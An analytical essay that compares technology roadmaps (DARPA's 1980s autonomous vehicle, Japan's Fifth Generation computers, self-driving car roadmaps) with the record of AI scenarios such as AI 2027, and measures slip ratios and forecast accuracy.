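Anyone grading the plan in early November 1987 would have found the vehicle on schedule. It exceeded the required speed at its demonstration on 5 November and steered around plastic bins that engineers had placed on the road. A review panel visited the next day. DARPA dropped the remaining milestones on the panel's advice, then cancelled the whole vehicle programme the following April.

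The vehicle could do less than its speeds suggested. Its vision changed with the light, and in autumn the low sun glittering on pebbles in the road disrupted it. Time magazine reported that it mistook shadows for logs and had trouble at intersections. The engineers needed one road-following program for flat ground and another for hills, and the hill program failed on curves. In open country they chose routes free of obstacles too small for the sensors to detect. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher on the review panel, called the programme "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques to get it through the next demonstration.

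Road speed was a poor measure of progress. By the end of the 1980s, a team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had driven a van at 100 km/h on the autobahn, faster than DARPA's target for 1990. The van followed road edges and markings but couldn't detect obstacles.

### Where the chain broke

A vehicle that needs better vision, better planning and a faster computer should tend to be late, because it has to wait for whichever comes last (merge bias). DARPA kept its vehicle on time by not waiting. It hired Martin Marietta in August 1984 but did not sign up most of the vision researchers until 1985 and 1986, and it added an extra demonstration in May 1985. Martin Marietta therefore bought most of the parts off the shelf. The missing inputs made the vehicle less capable, which a comparison of dates alone would not have shown.

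Some research was used in the vehicle. From 1986 Carnegie Mellon University supplied software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and a new parallel computer arrived in 1987. But according to the National Research Council, the best vehicle systems ran at about 100 million instructions a second when the programme ended. That was at most a hundredth of what the planners had thought vision would need.

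More computing power alone would probably not have been enough. Roland and Shiman found that researchers were less optimistic about general machine vision in the early 1990s than ten years earlier. Expert systems did useful work in industry but failed outside their narrow specialities. In 1993 Frederick Hayes-Roth, one of the field's leading developers, wrote that the existing technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

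Combining the parts was a separate difficulty. Each research group had its own computers, programming languages and standards, and few had any incentive to make their work fit someone else's system. Brundage argues more generally that building one system with impressive language skills and another with impressive perception does not show that a single machine can have both. Drawing an arrow on a chart from each ability to the application presupposes that someone will combine them, but DARPA's plan set no date or budget for that work.

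Speech recognition fared much better. Roland and Shiman report that it met its numerical targets, partly because it ran on the more powerful computers the programme had paid for, which is how the chart was meant to work. In 1988 a Carnegie Mellon system called Sphinx recognised sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It worked for any speaker, even though the goal for that year allowed the system to adapt to each one. The planners had expected to rely heavily on stored templates and knowledge of phonetics, but Sphinx used statistical models learned from recordings.

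Interest from users also mattered. The army had no requirement for robot vehicles, and an officer complained that the programme's vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. Naval officers at Pearl Harbor tried out the battle-management software on live data while its developers were still building it, and it became the most successful of the three applications. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 hurt the whole programme, but DARPA had still spent about $1 billion on it by 1993. By then its main product was fast parallel computers for science, and machine intelligence was largely no longer one of its aims.

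A different machine reached the planned road speed in 1991, only a year late, for a slip ratio of 1.14 against the 1983 plan. It passed 80 km/h using a neural network that Dean Pomerleau had trained to steer at Carnegie Mellon. The network learned from a person's driving which features of the road mattered. DARPA's programme had given neural networks little weight.

Driving fast across open country took much longer. In 2005, five robot vehicles finished a 212 km desert course in a DARPA competition, and the winner averaged about 31 km/h. If the goal of 60 km/h was set for the end of the ten-year plan, the slip ratio had already reached 2.2 by 2005, when the winner averaged only about half the target speed.

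### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with a ten-year schedule. According to Roland and Shiman, the wish for machine translation was a large part of the motive, and the project alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. That alarm helped DARPA get its funding.

The Japanese planners chose logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and a billion such inferences a second, thousands of times more than the computers of the day. They intended it to run programs that understood speech and pictures, and a translator with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

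The engineers delivered the hardware more or less on time. By 1992 they had built parallel machines with up to 512 processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. The fastest machine exceeded 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. Hardly anyone outside the project wanted the machines, because ordinary workstations had become fast enough to run logic programs and were much cheaper. Workstations benefited from every improvement in mass-produced chips, while a small government project had to pay for each new version of its own design. In a two-year follow-up, the researchers adapted their software to run on standard computers.

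The planners had linked the translation milestone to the one for a faster inference machine, but meeting the inference milestone did almost nothing to bring good translation closer. Good general translation by computer arrived in the second half of the 2010s, with neural networks that learned from huge collections of translated text. If the date is 2016, when Google began to move its translation service to this method, the slip ratio is 3.4, though the meaning of 90% accuracy is debatable.

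### Self-driving cars

By the 2010s several companies were testing prototype self-driving cars on public roads, so driving roadmaps could draw on more evidence than DARPA had in 1983. Engineers describe automation in levels. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but a person has to take over when alerted. At level 4 nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within a defined area or type of road. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can.

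In 2015 EPoSS, a European industry association for smart electronic systems, published *European Roadmap Smart Systems for Automated Driving*, which drew on consultations with car makers and their suppliers. Its main dates are approximate:

| Stage | Roadmap | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 in simple conditions, such as motorway traffic jams | 2020 | Mercedes-Benz began selling it in Germany in 2022 |
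| Level 4 on motorways | 2025 | Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the United States in late 2025 |
| Level 4 in cities | 2030 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and ran a paid service across San Francisco from 2023 |

The first stage came two years late, a slip ratio of 1.4. If an American service counts, the last stage came in a third to a half of the predicted time, before the motorway stage that was supposed to prepare for it.

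The order makes sense for a company that sells cars. Motorways have no pedestrians or crossings, so they look like the natural place to start, and each year's model can do a little more than the last. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran taxis instead. It could restrict them to streets it had mapped in detail, fit sensors too expensive for most private cars and keep staff on call to give the software advice in situations it could not handle. A taxi also travels slowly in town and can usually stop safely, which is much harder at motorway speed.

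Waymo's driverless cars still had trouble on freeways in late 2026. California barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. At the end of November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two faults behind the recalls had no fix yet.

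These services are level 4 and cover only the places their operators have chosen. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2025" is therefore right for San Francisco but wrong for most of the world. The roadmap is easier to grade than most predictions about driving because it separates levels and types of road, though it gives no figure for how many cars or cities each stage should include.

### Two attempts at a map for AI as a whole

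In 2009, 13 researchers met to draw up a roadmap to human-level AI. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, they failed because each participant tended to favour a route that matched their own research. The organisers compared the task to climbing a mountain with many ways up, none clearly the easiest. The group settled for placing seven test scenarios on a chart whose axes came from theories of child development. Neither axis showed time, so the chart contains no dated predictions to grade.

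The seven scenarios can still be compared with what AI could do in 2026:

| Scenario | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding stories and scenes | Largely achieved |
| Reading comprehension | Achieved by language models |
| Learning school subjects | Achieved for written work |
| Learning to play unfamiliar video games | Achieved for many games, often with far more practice than a person needs |
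| Learning what a preschool child learns | Achieved for language, but not for handling objects |
| Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen (the Wozniak test) | No robot known to do it reliably |
| Doing the ordinary jobs that people are paid for (the Nilsson test) | Achieved for many computer tasks, but not across the range of human jobs |

In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that up to half of the milestones had arguably been met already. The chart was less accurate about their order. It placed preschool learning below school learning, as in a child's life, but language models could pass school and university exams while robots still had trouble with objects that a four-year-old handles easily.

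The next large attempt was *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), from the main professional association for AI and the Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computer scientists. More than 100 researchers contributed to the roadmap, which grouped two decades of proposed research under three headings: integrated intelligence (combining separate abilities and giving machines broad knowledge of the world), meaningful interaction (conversation and teamwork with people), and self-aware learning (building systems that learn from few examples and can assess the limits of what they have learned).

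Language technology advanced faster than this schedule. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. By 2023 anyone with an internet connection could hold a long conversation with a machine about almost any subject, and by 2026 such systems were also writing software and working through long tasks on their own. Much of what the researchers had hoped for in the first two areas therefore existed within the first seven years of the 20-year programme.

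The third area has moved more slowly. Language models in 2026 still produced wrong answers that sounded confident, and robots that learn dependably in ordinary homes remained a research problem. The target date for these goals is about 2039, so they aren't late. The document was also an agenda for public funding, which was a reason to describe problems as needing decades of support. A researcher who privately expected a breakthrough within three years might still have signed it.

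The roadmap mostly missed the method of training one network on ever more text, which turned out to produce knowledge, conversation and some reasoning. Six months before the roadmap, OpenAI had published GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, which already wrote fairly coherent paragraphs after training only on text from the web. The roadmap treats deep learning as an important component, to be combined with explicit reasoning and with large public stores of knowledge that machines could consult. It also recommends shared computing power and data on a national scale, which would have been useful for either approach.

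### The route and the date

In several of these cases the ability arrived by a method that the planners had left out or treated as secondary, sometimes later than forecast and sometimes earlier. Neural networks reached 80 km/h on the road one year late and produced good translations more than 20 years late, while language models could hold broad conversations well before the date in the 2019 agenda. Taxi fleets brought driverless cars to cities years before European car makers expected them. A forecast that assumes the wrong method may therefore be too early or too late. Most of the reasoning behind its date no longer holds, and if the date still proves accurate, that is partly luck.

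Goals that required machines to handle unfamiliar physical surroundings were the most consistently late. Fast cross-country driving took more than twice as long as DARPA had planned, and the coffee test from 2009 was still unmet 17 years later. Goals that researchers could pursue with recorded speech or text did better, even when the planners chose the wrong method, perhaps because a new method could spread quickly once someone found it.

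Brundage suggested replacing intuition with explicit models that separately represent computing power, human research effort and the links between subfields. Such a model might also predict the order in which tasks will become easy to automate, without dates. An explicit model would make the assumptions easier to check, but the driving roadmap and the 2009 chart got the order wrong. DARPA calculated how much computing its vehicle needed, but the calculation did not help predict that a small neural network would steer better than the software it had planned for.

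## Dated AI scenarios graded so far

The first dates in *AI 2027* fell a few months after its publication, so grading could begin early. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own 2025 predictions. They judged that quantitative progress was at 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI Futures Project raised the figure to about 75% in a note added in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it between 70% and 90%.

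### How the weighting moves the score

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions, then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Without the grouping, the 15 multipliers had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap comes mainly from computing power, which accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions and grew nearly on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%, because (15 × 0.75 − 7) / 8 = 0.53. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can track abilities directly. Their reason is sensible, but they gave it in the same post as the results.

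### The individual lines

| Line | Predicted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon | Two published curves | 1.04 or 0.66 of the predicted pace |
| AI research uplift | | 0.17 of the predicted pace |
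| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified is a test in which models fix bugs from real software projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland took 72% as the starting score and predicted a rise of 13 points, but the best model improved on it by 2.5. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated progress. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the best was 81%.

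Actual revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, and the gap then widened. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Anthropic's revenue was already above the scenario's $55 billion for the end of the year.

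Valuation looked slow in February, at 44% of the predicted pace. Lifland pointed out in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend by spring. Investors usually set a private company's value when it raises money, so the figure stays flat for months and then jumps, and its measured pace depends heavily on the date of grading.

The 17% for research uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the work of AI developers, is easy to misread. A writer at Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that it was far behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they now thought AI had helped less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old estimate for April.

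Suppose a spectator thinks a runner is at kilometre 10 and predicts kilometre 20 an hour later. The runner was actually at kilometre 2 and reaches kilometre 12. The spectator had the speed right, but the runner seems to have covered only 2 of the 10 predicted kilometres when progress is measured from kilometre 10. The runner is 48 minutes behind the prediction, and the delay won't grow if the speed holds.

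The start of the scenario's takeoff would move from January 2027 to 2035 if the true pace is 17% of the scenario's, but only to around October 2027 if events lag the scenario by a fixed period of about nine months.

METR measures the coding time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In February the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the central curve from the group's April 2025 model. The graph the group originally shared had an error that made the curve steeper, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. If the whole scenario moved at the first pace, the takeoff would start in December 2026. At the second, it would start in December 2027.

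Even the favourable comparison may not last. The central curve reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought progress was on track for 6 hours by then, which is a twentieth of that, or more than four doublings short. The curve steepens over time, so staying on pace will be harder than it was in 2025.

Research uplift, the prediction with the worst score in February, moved the other way. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues then calculated that the part of this speedup due to AI put reality five months ahead of the scenario. If that is right, research uplift was ahead of schedule by November, while the prediction that had seemed exact was probably well behind.

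### Moving the takeoff

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence happens in 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75 times, it would start 28 months after publication instead of 21 and end after 44 months instead of 33. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
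| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | July note | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The start of the takeoff differs by about 13 months between the first row and the last, although the same group graded the same scenario each time, all within half a year.

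These dates also assume a constant pace, and the February figure covers only about nine months. At a pace of 0.65, about six months of the scenario's events happened in that time, leaving 15 months of the scenario before the takeoff. The takeoff would begin in April 2027 if the pace rose to 1 from January 2026, or in mid-2028 if it fell to 0.5. The pace could change in either direction, since processor clock speeds fell further behind their roadmap every few years, while the Human Genome Project made slow progress on cost at first and finished early.

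The assumption of a constant pace fits this scenario poorly because the scenario describes progress that speeds itself up. If AI research tools are stronger than predicted, as the November estimate suggests, the later steps could catch up with the scenario's dates.

### Tests that change before the grading

Some of the predictions refer to tests that researchers have since replaced. OSWorld measures how well a model carries out basic tasks on a computer. The scenario's forecast for mid-2025 was 65%, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator. A typical person scores about 70%. Researchers later issued a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. On it, Operator's score fell to 31%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to 36%. If the change hurt one model and helped another, there is no simple way to convert scores between the two versions.

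*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from October 2025, treats the old and new versions of the benchmark as interchangeable. One model reached 62% on the new version in late September and another system reached 70% on 3 October, so the review counts the prediction as about a month late.

The same review is also more favorable to the scenario on SWE-bench. It lists scores of 80% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 82% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by the end of September. These scores come from letting the model try a task several times and picking the best attempt. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 74.5% for Opus 4.1. The scenario didn't specify which kind of score it meant, so the shortfall in mid-2025 was either 5 or 10.5 points.

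The review concludes that progress was late by "weeks, not months". One commenter, using scores from repeated attempts for both dates, found that the best score had risen by 2 points a month instead of the predicted 3, a pace of 0.67, which is close to the February figure. Both descriptions are accurate, since a few weeks is a large share of a five-month horizon. At the same pace, the takeoff predicted for January 2027 would come about ten months late.

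In August the group removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from its score because they were old. Benchmark progress had been slower than predicted and computing had been nearly on pace, so the net effect of removing both isn't obvious, but the August range and the 65% are based on different sets of predictions. The new set includes how prominent AI is in public opinion, which AI Futures Project calls its biggest error. The survey chosen to measure this showed no progress. But public attention has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so including it makes the average a worse guide to when takeoff will happen.

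### Who does the grading, and what they can grade

Kokotajlo and Lifland published a spreadsheet of their quantitative verdicts, which don't seem lenient. The outside review in October was more generous. Their own qualitative verdicts are looser. They graded most of the descriptions as on pace, including some that were already true when they wrote them, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules. They acknowledged that that one was an easy prediction.

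In the story for the second half of 2025, models also stop causing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Kokotajlo and Lifland listed this as a possible counterexample but did not decide whether it counted, because users had partly provoked Grok and the prediction covered only unprovoked incidents.

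An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026 its maintainer listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging", meaning they showed some early signs, and 9 were not yet testable. Confirmed predictions made up 26% of the total. Adding those ahead and on track gives 51%, and leaving out the emerging and untestable ones raises this to 87%. None of the six grades means that a prediction was wrong. The worst is "behind", which assumes that the predicted event will still happen, although the scenario may be wrong about the events themselves.

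The tracker's maintainer also noticed that security problems were appearing before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. In the scenario, an AI becomes a highly capable hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself.

The 2026 chapters have had mixed results so far. AI Futures Project considers the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It calls the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, because China's government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects or given them first claim on computing power. It also judged that the leading American companies hadn't reached the story's level of security.

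A scenario can get low marks for such details without being badly wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the group chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether AI systems would be misaligned, but then had to fill in specifics it considered unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals of the AIs in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. A grader who marks every sentence should therefore expect many misses, even from a well-calibrated writer.

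The milestones that made *AI 2027* famous are not due until 2027. A commenter at Second Thoughts objected that the scenario describes a fairly ordinary continuation of trends until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that being right about the trends doesn't imply being right about the leap. DARPA's self-driving vehicle was also on schedule until its harder milestones came near. Lifland expects some evidence about the leap before it happens, though he thinks the evidence will need careful interpretation. In February he and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

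### The group's own dates

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts have moved both earlier and later since publication. The table gives median dates, except in the last row. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.

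| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

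In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. Lifland attributes his shift to corrections in the group's model, a new version of it, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down. Over the next seven months, both men moved their dates for the Automated Coder about two years earlier.

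*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the turn in April. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months. More than a third of his shift could therefore come from lowering the required time horizon rather than from faster progress.

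The August update added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programming. It assumes that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the factor needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's factor, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself considered too low, and a survey of Anthropic's employees gave 4. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029. Starting from 4, it gives September 2027.

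Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods, based on time horizons, programming speed and revenue, gave strikingly similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and all three fed into the same larger model, so their agreement adds less evidence than it appears to, as with the two laws for forecasting technology costs. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

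Lifland and colleagues changed their minds again within three months. In November, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either something quite unlikely happened, the model was overconfident, or the new estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times.

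A two-year swing is consistent with the earlier forecasts, which had wide ranges. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. But the swings show that the month in such a forecast means little. If half a year of news typically moves the median by a year or more, "November 2027" is better read as "some time in the next few years, perhaps soon". According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, then stayed fairly steady for the next five years, between 2027 and the end of 2030.

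Since August, the group's forecasts have stated when a milestone will arrive if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had never settled whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they didn't. If governments do slow AI down and no milestone arrives in 2027, the forecast will be untested, like the 1976 fusion schedules that Congress never funded.

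### Two earlier scenarios

*What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's scenario from August 2021, has a longer record. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. The grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share fully right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
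| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

Predictions for later years were less accurate, but 19 correct out of 35 is a good result for a detailed story written the year before ChatGPT came out. The grader also scored each prediction for difficulty, and most experts had not already expected any of the wrong ones. Technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which the grader counted among his most impressive predictions.

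Some events came earlier than he predicted. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2022 and that the United States restricted chip exports to China the same year, while he had predicted 2025 and 2024 respectively. New chip factories came later than he expected. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate political worlds. In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had basically missed on propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes unnoticed.

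He correctly predicted that AI agents able to use a computer would appear in 2025, but he expected companies to train language models on games. They used mathematics, programming and web research instead, and he told Collier that he hadn't considered how much it costs to process video. He also said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. The essay is well known partly because its predictions turned out well, so its score is weak evidence of how accurate 2021 scenarios were in general.

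*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, an independent grader assessed eight of its main predictions. The grader rated three as on track, including the growth of computing power and investment, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that freely available models would fade while the leading companies' secrets protected their lead. Chinese developers had released open models that the grader put three to six months behind the best. Some readers thought "wrong" was too harsh because the best models were still proprietary.

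In March 2026, another reviewer called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate at the time of the review was $60 billion. But Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Whether the prediction came true depends on whether Aschenbrenner meant one company or several. Either way, the reviewer judged it before the deadline, while revenue was still rising quickly.

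### Forecasters who were too slow

AI forecasts outside these scenarios have mostly erred in the other direction. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its effects, reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Things they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18 months, a slip ratio of 1 to 3.

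| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics problems), Todd | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), Todd | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success, most forecasters | End of 2026 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue of $90 billion a year, superforecasters | End of 2026 | Above $100 billion by July 2026 |
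| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They expected the milestone to take nearly 30 years, but it took less than two, which is a slip ratio of about 0.06. Todd had given it a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so they didn't underestimate everything. The underestimates they did make share a cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, many forecasts turned out too low for the same reason, so they are closer to one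 error than to five independent ones.

The result also depends on the period. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, forecasters overestimated scores on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, but expected only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned that year.

*AI 2027* did well compared with the superforecasters, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. However, in 2025 its authors moved their own predicted dates away from those in the scenario.

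The State of AI Report is a useful comparison because its forecasts look only a year ahead and its writers never edit the wording afterwards. The share of hits fell from 53% for the 2018–2024 editions to 20% for 2025, which had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. Ten forecasts are too few to show a real decline. In the earlier editions, counting partial hits as half, forecasts about companies and products scored 75%, those about hardware 44%, and those about investment and geopolitics 38% each. Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened later.

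### A laboratory's own deadline

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. OpenAI's account, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had met the goal according to its own metrics.

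According to OpenAI's data, AI agents at the company were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Needing this help is consistent with working "under human direction", but a stricter definition of an intern might have excluded it. People also still set the research priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning.

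OpenAI was setting a target rather than making a forecast, and it controlled the funding and how the goal was defined and measured. A slip ratio of about 1 is therefore good evidence that the company could plan a year of its own work, but weaker evidence that outsiders can predict AI progress to the month. OpenAI also warns that research as a whole will probably speed up by less than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

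## Does the roadmap record apply to AI?

The histories of disks, fusion reactors and carbon capture suggest adding years to the later dates in *AI 2027*. The recent history of AI forecasting suggests the opposite, since progress was faster than most forecasters expected. The choice between them depends on which older cases AI development resembles, and in which respects.

### Reasons to expect the usual delays

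In a dated AI scenario, as in a roadmap, each milestone depends on earlier ones, so a late input can delay everything after it. Some inputs are physical, such as the chips, electricity and buildings needed to train larger models. The machines that print the most advanced chips reached factories about nine years later than an industry expert had thought possible. But computing power was the part of *AI 2027* closest to schedule in 2025, so there are stronger reasons to expect delays in research and institutions.

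FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*. The company's *AI 2027 Update*, written in April 2026, describes how five of its forecasters adapted the scenario group's models a year earlier. They concluded that a superhuman coder would probably not arrive until 2032. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters cited research bottlenecks, commercial incentives that pull companies towards other work, and government intervention.

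The US government did intervene in February 2026, when the defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A judge blocked the designation. The evaluator METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed that year, so even a severe dispute with the government doesn't seem to have slowed its research much. FutureSearch still considered all three obstacles real but doubted that they would cause so much delay, and it moved its date from 2032 to 2031.

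The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, adoption by individual users, and spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a better model doesn't immediately change an industry.

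Safety is one of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, shows why users are cautious. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

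Habits and organisation also limit how quickly a new technology has an effect. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they rebuilt their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

This argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They also decline to write dated scenarios, which they think make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence soon. This is consistent with their view, but the lack of dates makes that view hard to grade.

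Revenue is probably the best evidence against slow adoption, since it reflects how much people use AI as well as how many have tried it. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covered. Still, firms can pay for a tool long before they reorganise their work around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

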